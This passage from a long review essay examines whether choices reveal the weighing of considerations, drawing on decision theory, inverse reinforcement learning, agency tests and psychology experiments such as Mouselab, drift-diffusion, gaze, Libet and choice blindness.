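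Dietrich and List, who are mentalists, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason to decide in advance what counts as evidence, since verbal reports or physiological measurements might distinguish between two theories that predict the same choices.

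Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading when the theory is used to describe people, but argues that we can't do without the behaviourist one when it is used to tell them how to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even on description, arguing that someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should still interpret preference behaviourally. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, denies that the two positions are sharply distinct. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and he argues that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs.

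Dietrich and List seem to be right about process. Atun and colleagues' one-attribute chooser and error-prone adder had the same estimated weights, but accuracy and response times helped to tell them apart. Still, someone can be a mentalist about utility without believing that people weigh considerations. The woman might want the weekend more than the dinner, as a fact about her mind, without ever multiplying anything by a probability.

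### The dispute over as-if models

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory in 1948 by giving up any claim about how people make decisions. They wrote that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". In their view, the theory's validity did not depend on whether people report making such calculations or psychologists find any trace of them. Friedman extended this defence to other economic models in 1953. His best-known comparison is with an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion.

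This defence is reasonable for predicting choices in familiar conditions, but weaker when conditions change. A player who has learned by practice and one who solves equations may make the same shots on a normal table, but only the second could immediately adjust for a known tilt. The process therefore also matters for predicting behaviour outside the range already observed.

Behavioural economists promised more realism than Friedman did. In prospect theory, one of their main models, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities, so someone might treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, object that such models are almost surely wrong as descriptions of what goes on in people's minds. They argue that behavioural economists added parameters to fit people's choices instead of finding a process that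 would explain them.

Gerd Gigerenzer and others prefer to explain choices with heuristics. One of these, the priority heuristic, makes a few comparisons in a fixed order. Suppose a person can have £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100. She first compares the worst outcomes, £40 and nothing. The gap is more than a tenth of the best prize, so she stops and takes the £40. If the gap had been less than a tenth, she would have gone on to compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and so on.

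Moscati argues that this model is also only an as-if model. Its proponents don't expect people to use it when one option's expected value is at least twice the other's. To know that the rule applies here, the person would have to work out that the gamble is worth £50 on average and compare this with £40, which is the arithmetic she was supposed to avoid by using the rule.

He also thinks that calling the calculation unconscious is only a roundabout way of admitting that it is as-if. He argues that because nobody can observe an unconscious calculation by introspection, the only evidence for it is that it accounts for people's choices. That seems too quick, because experimenters can also measure how accurate people are, how long they take and what they look at. His argument that people are bad at mental arithmetic has a similar weakness, because people may be able to combine several quantities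 without doing sums in their heads, as the participants in *Fast and effective* seem to have done.

### Two rules that always agree

Quite different processes can produce the same choices, as an example proves. A cyclist compares two used bicycles on three yes/no attributes: whether the bicycle fits her, whether it has gears and whether it has lights. One procedure gives 4 points for fit, 2 for gears and 1 for lights, and chooses the bicycle with the higher total. The other checks the attributes in that order of importance, stops at the first one on which the bicycles differ, and chooses the bicycle with a yes.

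Suppose one bicycle fits but has neither gears nor lights, while the other doesn't fit but has both. The totals are 4 and 3, so the adder takes the one that fits. The person who stops early takes it too, without looking at the gears or lights.

The two procedures agree on all 28 pairs of the eight possible bicycles. If only one bicycle fits, it gains 4 points, and the other can win back at most 2 + 1 = 3. If they match on fit and only one has gears, that one gains 2 and can lose at most 1. In general, a sum always agrees with the stopping rule when each weight exceeds the total of all the weights after it.

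As-if weighing is therefore true of both cyclists, but implicit weighing is not true of the one who stops early, because only one attribute ever decides her choice. An observer could not distinguish the two by watching any number of further choices between such bicycles.

Other choices would be more informative because they could not come from any rule that compares features in a fixed order and stops at the first difference. Suppose a cyclist chooses a bike with only a good fit over one with only good gears and over one with only good lights, but chooses a bike with both good gears and good lights over the one with only a good fit. A cyclist who compared fit first would have chosen the bike with the good fit every time. One who compared gears or lights first would have chosen the bike with only that feature over the bike with only a good fit.

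Even so, this cyclist may not be using weights. She could count how many attributes each bicycle has and settle ties by the most important attribute on which they differ. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 lead to the same choice as that rule for every pair. Choices can rule out particular processes, but some other process will always fit them, because she could have memorised an answer for each pair.

### Weights in a softmax policy

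These two rules are deterministic, but the same problem arises for policies that assign probabilities. The formula that turned the flats' totals into probabilities is called softmax. Dividing the probability of one flat by that of the other and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

ln [π(B)/π(A)] = [V(B) − V(A)]/τ = Σᵢ (wᵢ/τ)[xᵢ(B) − xᵢ(A)]

When each score is a weighted sum of features, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the differences between the options' features. With τ = 0.1, rent contributes −1.5, commute +1.5 and light +0.6, which add up to 0.6. The odds in favor of flat B are then e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, so totals of 0.58 and 0.64 lead to flat B about 65% of the time.

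Someone who sees only the choices can recover the ratios wᵢ/τ but not the weights. Doubling every weight and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the observer can't distinguish a renter who cares twice as much from one who is half as random. The observer also can't tell where the randomness comes in. The renter might compute a fixed total for each flat and then choose partly at random, or her valuations might fluctuate from moment to moment while she always takes the flat that seems best. If the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, both processes produce exactly the same probabilities.

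A softmax at the end of a neural network is not evidence that the network weighs considerations, because any policy that gives every action some chance can be written as a softmax. Each action's score only has to be τ times the logarithm of its probability, where τ is the softmax temperature. Requiring the scores to be a weighted sum of features is a real constraint, because the same weights on the same features must then fit every pair of options. Researchers test for this regularity when they fit such models to language models' choices. If it holds, they have good evidence that the language model chooses as if it were weighing considerations, but they still don't know what happens inside the network.

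### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer the goal behind an observed policy. They represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, if every action earns zero, every policy is optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Their method gives a usable answer, but the preference for a large margin comes from the researcher.

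Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, since people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π then has to find a pair that satisfies

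p(R) = π

Any reward function is compatible with any policy π, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Imagine a man who eats porridge every morning, whatever else is on the table. Armstrong and Mindermann's three simplest kinds of explanation would run as follows:

1. He has no preferences at all, and his planner outputs porridge regardless.
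2. He gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
3. He gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.

All three will always predict the same breakfast. Watching him in more situations won't help, because the observer already knows what he would do in each.

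Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Each of the strange explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic account of the man's tastes and biases would take a longer program. Reversing the sign of both his reward and his planner gives an account in which he wants the opposite of everything he seems to want, and this account is about as short as the realistic one. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

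Any sane observer would reject the third explanation, because she knows things about people that she couldn't learn from the man's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise argue that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Observers have much less of this background knowledge about an unfamiliar network.

This also explains why the renter's weights seemed easier to recover. The softmax formula already assumed that her planner errs at random and makes worse errors less often. If a man who wants to stop smoking keeps giving in, a researcher who makes this assumption will conclude that he values smoking highly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the problem as fundamentally ambiguous. Any method needs a model of how preferences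 lead to behaviour, and in people this relationship is very complex.

### Propose, promote and act

Different processes can produce the same choices, so another approach is to define deliberation by the steps a system goes through. *Deliberation Everywhere* (Sourbut, 2022) divides it into three steps: the system proposes candidates, promotes some and demotes others by some criterion, and acts on the result. A reaction is the limiting case in which the system proposes only one candidate and so has nothing to compare.

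By this definition, a thermostat reacts, because it adjusts the heating without considering alternatives. So does a single step of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, because it computes one direction of change and follows it. An ant colony deliberates about where to find food. Its workers try many paths, and those that find good food leave chemical signals that attract others, although no individual ant has to compare anything. Natural selection also deliberates, by trying random variations and keeping those that succeed. Reacting is not always a worse way to reach a goal. Natural selection is slow because most of the variations it tries are bad, whereas the changes gradient descent computes are good enough that it needs to try only one at a time.

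Sourbut thinks that a network trained by reward to choose from a fixed list of actions deliberates "in a very basic way". The list supplies the proposals, the network's scores promote some over others, and a line of code picks the action. This loosely fits the broader definition of deliberation as a comparison of options. But the designers wrote the list and the final comparison, so these don't show that the network learned to deliberate. The scores might also depend on a single cue, and then the network would be comparing options without weighing several considerations.

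The classification can also depend on trivial details of design. Suppose one engineer gives a self-driving car's network two outputs, a score for braking and a score for not braking, and the car takes the action with the higher score. A second engineer gives the network one output, the braking score minus the other score, and the car brakes whenever it is above zero. The two cars brake on the same occasions. Yet under a literal reading of Sourbut's definition, the first network deliberates and the second merely reacts.

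Sourbut accepts that describing a system this way involves some arbitrary choices. He also admits that the framework can feel vacuous, since it applies to everything, even a rock, if reactions count as a degenerate kind of deliberation. It is mainly useful for raising more specific questions, such as where a system's proposals come from and whether it learned to compare them. In 2022 he thought it was unclear whether any artificial system had learned to deliberate.

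### Systems that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, set a stricter test, though for agency, not deliberation. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as any plug, but the rock fails this test because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

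Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The chances reverse, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

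Experiments like this can reveal more than watching the mouse in unchanged conditions. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice once it gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such interventions can identify a system's decisions and what they are for, given certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose optimally once they know about a change. People with systematic biases don't do this, so the method only partly avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

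A trained network that scores a fixed list of actions passes Sourbut's test but usually fails this one. Its weights stay fixed after training, so if the brake pedal starts to accelerate the car, the network will still press it when a child appears. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a learned policy is generally not an agent by itself, though the training process is, because retraining would produce a different policy. They treat the thermostat the same way, since it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

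A network might still respond to new consequences without retraining if its input describes them. A language model that reads that two buttons have swapped functions may press the other one, even though its weights haven't changed. One could describe this as a new policy or as the same fixed policy applied to a new situation. Both descriptions are also available for a person who hears about the swap, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions will have different effects.

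Adapting in this way doesn't require weighing, since the mouse may learn from repeated trials and care only about cheese. But the test does distinguish between systems that behave identically in ordinary conditions. Psychologists use a related method to test for habits, in which they change how much an outcome is worth.

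## Experiments that trace how people reach a choice

The two cyclists always choose the same bicycle, but an observer could tell them apart by watching what they read. The cyclist who adds up the attributes has to check every one for both bicycles, while the other can stop at the first difference. Psychologists use the term "process tracing" for experiments that record such steps.

### What the records contain

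An information board is a table of options and attributes with hidden cells. To see the rent of flat A, a renter turns over a card or, in computer versions such as Mouselab, moves the pointer onto a box that closes when she moves away. The experimenter records which cells she opens, in what order and for how long. If she is adding up a total score for each flat, she should read the same amount about every flat, and will probably finish one before starting the next. If she is choosing by rent, she should read the rents and skip most of the other cells.

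Researchers often summarise the order with an index devised by the psychologist John Payne:

(moves within an option − moves within an attribute) / (moves within an option + moves within an attribute)

The index runs from +1, for someone who reads one flat at a time, to −1, for someone who compares all the flats on one attribute at a time. Ulf Böckenholt and Linda Hynan warned in 1994 that it also depends on how many flats and attributes the table has. If someone opens cells at random in a table of 12 flats and 4 attributes, 3 of the other cells will always belong to the same flat as the current one and 11 to the same attribute. The index will then average about (3 − 11)/(3 + 11) = −0.57, which wrongly suggests that the person is comparing flats by attribute.

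Boards may also change the process they record. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argued in 2008 that hidden cells make people take in information piece by piece, which would prevent them from combining it all at once. Eye-tracking studies avoid this problem by leaving everything visible and recording where people look. But a renter can ignore a number she looks at or use one she remembers without looking at it again.

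In think-aloud studies, people say what they are thinking as they choose. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud barely changed people's accuracy, but asking them to explain their thinking did change their accuracy. A transcript can contain explicit weighing, but a person whose transcript contains none may still have weighed considerations implicitly, because people can't describe a process they aren't conscious of.

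Response times are the easiest record to collect, but they are hard to interpret on their own because a slow answer may come from a close comparison, a cautious person or small type.

### How people change strategy

In an experiment published in 1976, Payne had people choose among flats while thinking aloud and looking up details on an information board. He varied the number of flats from 2 to 12 and the number of attributes from 4 to 12. With two flats, people generally read the same amount about each, as weighing requires. With more flats, they rejected some after reading very little, often because of a single bad feature, and then compared the rest more thoroughly. Adding attributes made people read a smaller share of the available information, but later research found less consistent evidence that it changes their strategy.

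The number of options matters so much because it affects how many steps a choice takes. With two flats and three attributes, the weighted sum takes 17 steps (6 readings, 6 multiplications, 4 additions and 1 comparison). With 12 flats and 12 attributes, it takes 431. Choosing by rent alone takes 3 steps in the small problem and 23 in the large one.

Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson built their theory on counts of this kind. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), they simulated several strategies and recorded how many elementary steps each needed and how good its choices were. No shortcut did well in every situation. Choosing the option that was best on the most important attribute worked well when that attribute mattered far more than the others, and poorly when they all mattered about equally. Under a tight deadline, several shortcuts made better choices than a weighing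 procedure that ran out of time.

They then used Mouselab to see whether people adapt in the same way. Participants chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The gambles in a set shared the same four probabilities, which therefore acted as attribute weights. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, people read less and concentrated on that outcome. With 25 seconds to choose, they mostly read faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also shifted towards comparing the gambles one payoff at a time.

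These results count against any single description of how people choose, including Franklin's. They also raise a version of the regress problem, because a renter who has to weigh effort against accuracy before picking a strategy needs a strategy for that decision too. One way to avoid the regress is to learn from results which strategy to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) had people judge repeatedly which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them whether they were right. Participants gradually moved towards whichever strategy earned more, whether that was deciding on one reason or weighing several. The choice of strategy can therefore be model-free, based on what has worked before.

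The 1976 finding doesn't depend entirely on Payne's index, which moves towards −1 as flats are added, even when people read at random. People also read unequal amounts about different flats and said aloud that they were eliminating some. But none of the records shows how people used the numbers they read, and someone may open every cell and then choose by rent alone.

### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein set out take-the-best in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). They proposed it for judgements about facts, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants, and other researchers later applied it to preferences. It works like this:

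1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you recognise both, think of the most reliable cue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
3. If one city has the feature and the other is not known to have it, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go to the next most reliable cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

Reliability here means validity, the share of correct answers among the pairs on which the cue gives an answer:

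validity = R / (R + W)

A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of right answers it gives and W the number of wrong ones. Among the large German cities, having a team in the top football division had a validity of 0.87. If neither city is the capital, no other cue with higher validity separates them, and only one has such a team, the person chooses the one with the team. She ignores universities, railway connections and everything else she knows, even if all of it favours the other city.

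Ignoring information reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard way of estimating weights, on 20 sets of real data. They fitted both methods to half of each set and tested them on the other half, where take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Regression fits some of the noise when it estimates many weights from few examples. This is a good reason for people to use take-the-best, but it isn't evidence that they do.

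Arndt Bröder tested that in four experiments with 210 participants, published in 2000. He rejected the hypothesis that everyone uses take-the-best. When he classified participants individually, up to 28% in one experiment and 53% in another appeared to use it, and charging for information made it more common. In later work with Stefanie Schiffer, he found that many people use it when they have to recall the facts, especially if they learned them as words rather than pictures.

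Most of these classifications are based on what people chose, but take-the-best also makes claims about how people search for information and when they stop. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003) tested its search, stopping and decision rules by having participants buy cues one at a time before picking a share. Only about a third of them consistently followed all three rules. Many bought more information after a cue had already favoured one share. They may have been weighing the cues, or only seeking reassurance before choosing the share already favoured.

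Critics also object that the theory becomes hard to refute once people have a toolbox of heuristics, since some tool will fit almost any result. Gigerenzer would reply that each heuristic suits particular conditions, and Bröder's finding about the price of information supports him. Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins (2004) suggested another answer, that one-reason decisions and full weighing are the same process with different stopping points. A person might gather cues in order, keep a running total of the evidence and stop when it is large enough. If she requires little evidence, she stops at the first cue that separates the options, as in take-the-best, and if she requires a lot, she adds up all the cues.

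### Evidence accumulation

The best-known model of this kind is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978 to explain how people recognise remembered items. It describes a decision as a quantity x that starts at zero and moves up or down until it hits a boundary. For the renter, x reaching +a means choosing flat B, and x reaching −a means choosing flat A. In each short interval dt, x changes by

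dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards B. In a model of preference, it depends on how much better B is. The last term is noise, where dW is a random step, as likely to favour A as B, and s sets its size. The noise represents everything that makes the evidence fluctuate, such as what she happens to remember or notice. The boundary a is how much evidence she requires before she chooses, so a cautious person has a higher boundary.

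These numbers determine both her choices and her speed:

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

Flat A scored 0.58 and flat B scored 0.64. This example assumes that s = 1 and that the drift, in units per second, is five times the difference between these totals, which makes it 0.3. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. Researchers separately add the time it takes to read the options and press a key.

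| Situation | Drift v | Boundary a | Chooses B | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B better by 0.06 | 0.3 | 1 | 65% | 0.97 s |
| B better by 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 77% | 0.90 s |
| B better by 0.30 | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 s |
| B better by 0.06, more cautious chooser | 0.3 | 2 | 77% | 3.58 s |

The formula for choices is again the softmax, here with τ = 0.1, but response times add information. The renter with the larger difference and the cautious renter both choose B 77% of the time, but the cautious one takes four times as long. Researchers can therefore separate drift from caution by fitting choices and times together. They still have to set one of the parameters in advance, usually s, because doubling v, a and s together leaves the predicted choices and times unchanged.

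In its simplest form, the model also predicts that mistakes take as long as correct choices, but people's mistakes are often slower. Ratcliff accounted for this by letting the drift vary from one decision to the next, which improves the fit but makes the model harder to prove wrong.

If several attributes each affect the drift, the model describes implicit weighing. To establish this, researchers have to show that changing each attribute while holding the others fixed changes the drift. The curve's good fit isn't enough, because a renter who looks only at rent, and keeps re-estimating how much the difference matters to her, would also choose faster and more reliably when the difference was large.

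### Totals or attributes

A renter who combines several attributes might work out a total for each flat and compare the totals. Or she might compare the flats on rent, then on commute, then on light, and add up the differences. With a weighted sum, flat B wins by 0.06 either way, so only evidence about the process can distinguish the two procedures. Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, list conflicting evidence from eye-tracking studies. Noguchi and Stewart (2014) found that people made a series of comparisons within single attributes, while Fiedler and Glöckner (2012) found that they seemed to combine the attributes of each option. In a mouse-tracking study of choices between sooner and later rewards, some people appeared to compare single attributes and others to combine each option's attributes.

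Lee and colleagues used lotteries to try to tell the procedures apart. Forty men each made 240 choices between two lotteries, such as a 90% chance of €20 and a 30% chance of €60. Both are worth €18 on average, but the largest number on the screen is the 90, which belongs to the safer lottery. In other pairs, the largest number was the riskier lottery's prize. If participants compared expected values, which number stood out shouldn't affect their choices.

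The difference in expected value and the most prominent number both affected what participants chose, how long they took and how far the mouse strayed from a straight path to the answer. The drift-diffusion model that best fitted the group compared amounts and probabilities separately and also compared expected values. Risk-averse participants seemed to focus on probability unless the prize was especially high, while the others seemed to focus on the prize unless its probability was especially low.

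The effect of the prominent number isn't decisive by itself, because a person who totals each lottery could also respond differently to the two kinds of pair if €60 is worth less than three times as much to them as €20. The combined model's better fit is more specific evidence, though it depends on which rival models the researchers included. Both procedures combine several considerations, so the dispute is more about how implicit weighing happens than whether it happens.

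### Gaze

A weighted sum has no place for where a person happens to look. Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel (2010) tracked people's eyes as they chose between snacks and found that they tended to choose what they had looked at longer. They explained this by discounting the snack the person isn't looking at. While she looks at the left one, the drift towards it is proportional to

V(left) − θV(right)

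and the roles swap when she looks right. Their best estimate of θ was about 0.3. Suppose she rates one snack 5 and the other 4. While she looks at the better snack, the evidence moves towards it at 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. While she looks at the worse one, it moves the other way at 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. If she divides her time equally, the better snack has a clear advantage. If she spends 60% of the time on the worse one, the advantage almost disappears, because 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52 and 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.50.

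People could also look longer at a snack because they already prefer it. Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) tested the causal direction by controlling how long each item stayed on the screen. Longer exposure made people somewhat more likely to choose foods they liked and less likely to choose foods they disliked, as expected if attention amplifies value.

The effect may not extend to more complicated choices. Pärnamets and colleagues (2015) reported that they could bias people's answers to moral questions by asking for a decision just after the person had looked long enough at one particular answer. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) used the same method and found a small effect in a visual task with no right answer, but none for moral judgements.

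### Coherence shifts

The values people give to attributes can change while they are deciding, but the models so far take those values as given and describe only how people combine them. In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021), 57 people rated 100 snacks for overall appeal, nutrition and pleasure, chose between the snacks in 50 pairs, and then rated them all again. The ratings of the chosen and rejected snacks were further apart the second time. The gap grew for overall appeal, for pleasure, and even for nutrition, which doesn't depend on what a person chooses.

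The shift was larger when the two snacks had started close together in overall appeal, and when each was better on a different attribute. For example, suppose one snack scores 90 and 30 on two equally important attributes, and the other scores 20 and 80. Each has a large lead on one attribute, so people's ratings should shift more than if the first scored 65 and 55 and the second 45 and 55, even though the snacks average 60 and 50 in both cases.

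According to Lee and Holyoak, earlier studies found such shifts in choices of restaurants and flats, in legal disputes and in moral questions. In some of these studies, the shifts began before people had made a firm decision. The importance people give each attribute can also change to fit the choice they are starting to favor.

This is a serious problem for a model that starts with fixed weights. Suppose that as the renter leans towards flat B, her weight for rent falls from 0.5 to 0.4, her weight for commute rises from 0.3 to 0.35, and her weight for light rises from 0.2 to 0.25. B's total is now 0.665 and A's is 0.535, so B's lead has more than doubled. If a researcher asks for her weights afterwards, they will predict her choice very well, partly because the choice shaped them. And if the weights shifted before she chose, she may have had no settled weights to base her choice on.

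Some of the apparent shift may be a statistical artefact of noisy ratings. Suppose a woman rates crackers at 62 and raisins at 58 on average, but the first time she happens to give crackers 58 and raisins 62. She chooses the crackers, and her second ratings match her averages. The crackers seem to have gained 4 points and the raisins to have lost 4, although her tastes never changed. Chen and Risen (2010) demonstrated this artefact by having people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The ratings still appeared to move towards the later choice. Lee and Holyoak cite several later studies in which the movement was significantly larger when the choice came between the ratings, so the artefact can't explain all of the shift.

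In four further experiments, they replaced the choice that came between the two rounds of ratings with other tasks, such as judging how similar two snacks were, and found the same general pattern. They conclude that actively considering the options in any way makes people's values more precise. But the artefact would also produce a shift without a choice, so the studies that compare the two orders are better evidence.

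If people refine their idea of a snack's value by considering it, then weighing partly creates the values it combines. The parallel model that often fitted best in Forst and Glöckner's experiment allows for this better than a sum does, because the favoured option can influence the considerations that support it. Franklin's method might be vulnerable too, since over three or four days someone who already leans one way could come to give more weight to the motives on that side.

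### Libet and arbitrary choices

All these studies rest on the assumption that something happening before a choice helps to determine it. A 1983 experiment by Benjamin Libet and colleagues seemed to show that the conscious intention comes too late to do so. Participants flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it and used a clock to report when they had first intended to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Lost in time* (2015), this build-up began on average 350 milliseconds before the reported intention and 500 milliseconds before the movement. Libet interpreted it as a sign of an unconscious decision.

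The timing is not entirely certain. In the replication described in *Lost in time*, one way of dating the start of the signal reversed the order for one participant, putting the intention before the signal. *The performance of mind* also objects that Libet's participants had already consciously agreed to move and had only the exact moment left to decide.

In earlier experiments on the readiness potential, participants chose when to move but had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they had nothing to weigh. Maoz and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people have reasons for. They showed 18 participants pairs of charities. In some blocks, participants chose which charity would receive $1,000. In others, they pressed either key and both charities received $500. The displays and movements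 were the same in both kinds of block.

Participants took 2.3 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 1.0 when it didn't. Their consequential choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices. Only when the choice mattered were they slower to decide between charities they had rated similarly, as evidence accumulation predicts.

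Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none that differed reliably from zero before consequential ones. Their first statistical test couldn't show whether the signal was absent or just weak. A second test, which measured the signal against a period closer to the movement, gave moderate evidence that it was absent. The difference remained when they compared each person's fastest consequential choices with that person's slowest arbitrary ones, though these still differed in speed by about a quarter of a second. A separate signal linked to preparing to move a particular hand didn't differ between the tasks.

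To explain the result, Maoz and colleagues extended a model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012), in which an arbitrary movement happens when random fluctuations in brain activity cross a boundary. Researchers compute the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. In this model, every recording ends in a crossing, so the average slopes towards the boundary even if nothing was decided until the end. In the extended model, random activity triggers arbitrary choices, while a separate process that accumulates value triggers consequential ones. When a person presses the key for a consequential choice, the random activity can therefore be at any level, and averaging produces only a slight slope.

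Later results don't agree on the difference between the tasks. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz (2025), tested 50 people who chose between options for money or for nothing. They expected the readiness potential before rewarded choices to be the same as or weaker than before unrewarded ones. It was stronger, but the evidence was modest, since the data were only about two to four times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Harder comparisons, which participants said involved more deliberation, did not produce a stronger signal than easy ones.

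Pech and colleagues point out that their participants earned money for themselves and had to wait at least a second before squeezing a handgrip, whereas the earlier participants gave money away and pressed a key as soon as they had decided. They also cite three studies that found no significant difference. One involved a game about saving a whale, another moral judgements that participants believed would influence real trials, and the third a 192-metre bungee jump. The statistics in those studies could not show that the signals were the same, and the samples may have been too small to detect a difference.

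So it is doubtful that the readiness potential is generally absent before choices that matter. Libet's interpretation also has a problem that doesn't depend on that result. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move. Build-ups of the readiness potential before the question were unrelated to the answers. They conclude that the signal does not reflect the onset of a conscious intention, although people may sometimes gain access to it when a task requires them to.

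None of this shows that conscious thought settles the choices that matter. Maoz and colleagues did not ask when participants became aware of deciding, and they say their study provides no positive evidence that consciousness is more involved in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones. They also expect deliberate choices to have their own neural precursors, probably in circuits that represent value. If a person's brain accumulated the value of two charities up to a boundary, she would have weighed them implicitly, and she might become aware of her decision only afterwards.

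## Weights that people and language models report, compared with their choices

If people can weigh two charities without being aware of it, they may also be wrong about why they chose one. Researchers have tested this by asking people, and more recently language models, what influenced a choice and comparing the answers with evidence of what actually influenced it.

### The claim that people don't know why they choose

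Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They thought that people explain a choice by relying on a theory about what plausibly causes such choices, and that these explanations can be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit.

In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

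In another study, students read a passage from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who read the description said it added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect, which suggests that both groups relied on the same theory of what makes a scene moving.

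Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, most had thought of making a pendulum, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Maier had shown some people a useless hint first, and all of them credited it instead of the swinging cord.

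These results show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson admit that for their own studies they picked situations where they expected people to make mistakes, though they add that they predicted the effects no better than their participants reported them. Critics soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

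Some of the influences were also too weak for people to notice in themselves. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pair as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pair made no difference for about half of the students who gave it. The experimenters could detect the influence by comparing groups, which no student could do.

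Position in a row also isn't a consideration, because it doesn't count for or against a pair of stockings. A shopper could be unaware of position's effect and still know how much she cares about softness and price. The stockings study couldn't test whether shoppers know this, because the pairs didn't differ in softness or price.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their experiments on what they call choice blindness address the same question. In the first, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of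 the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

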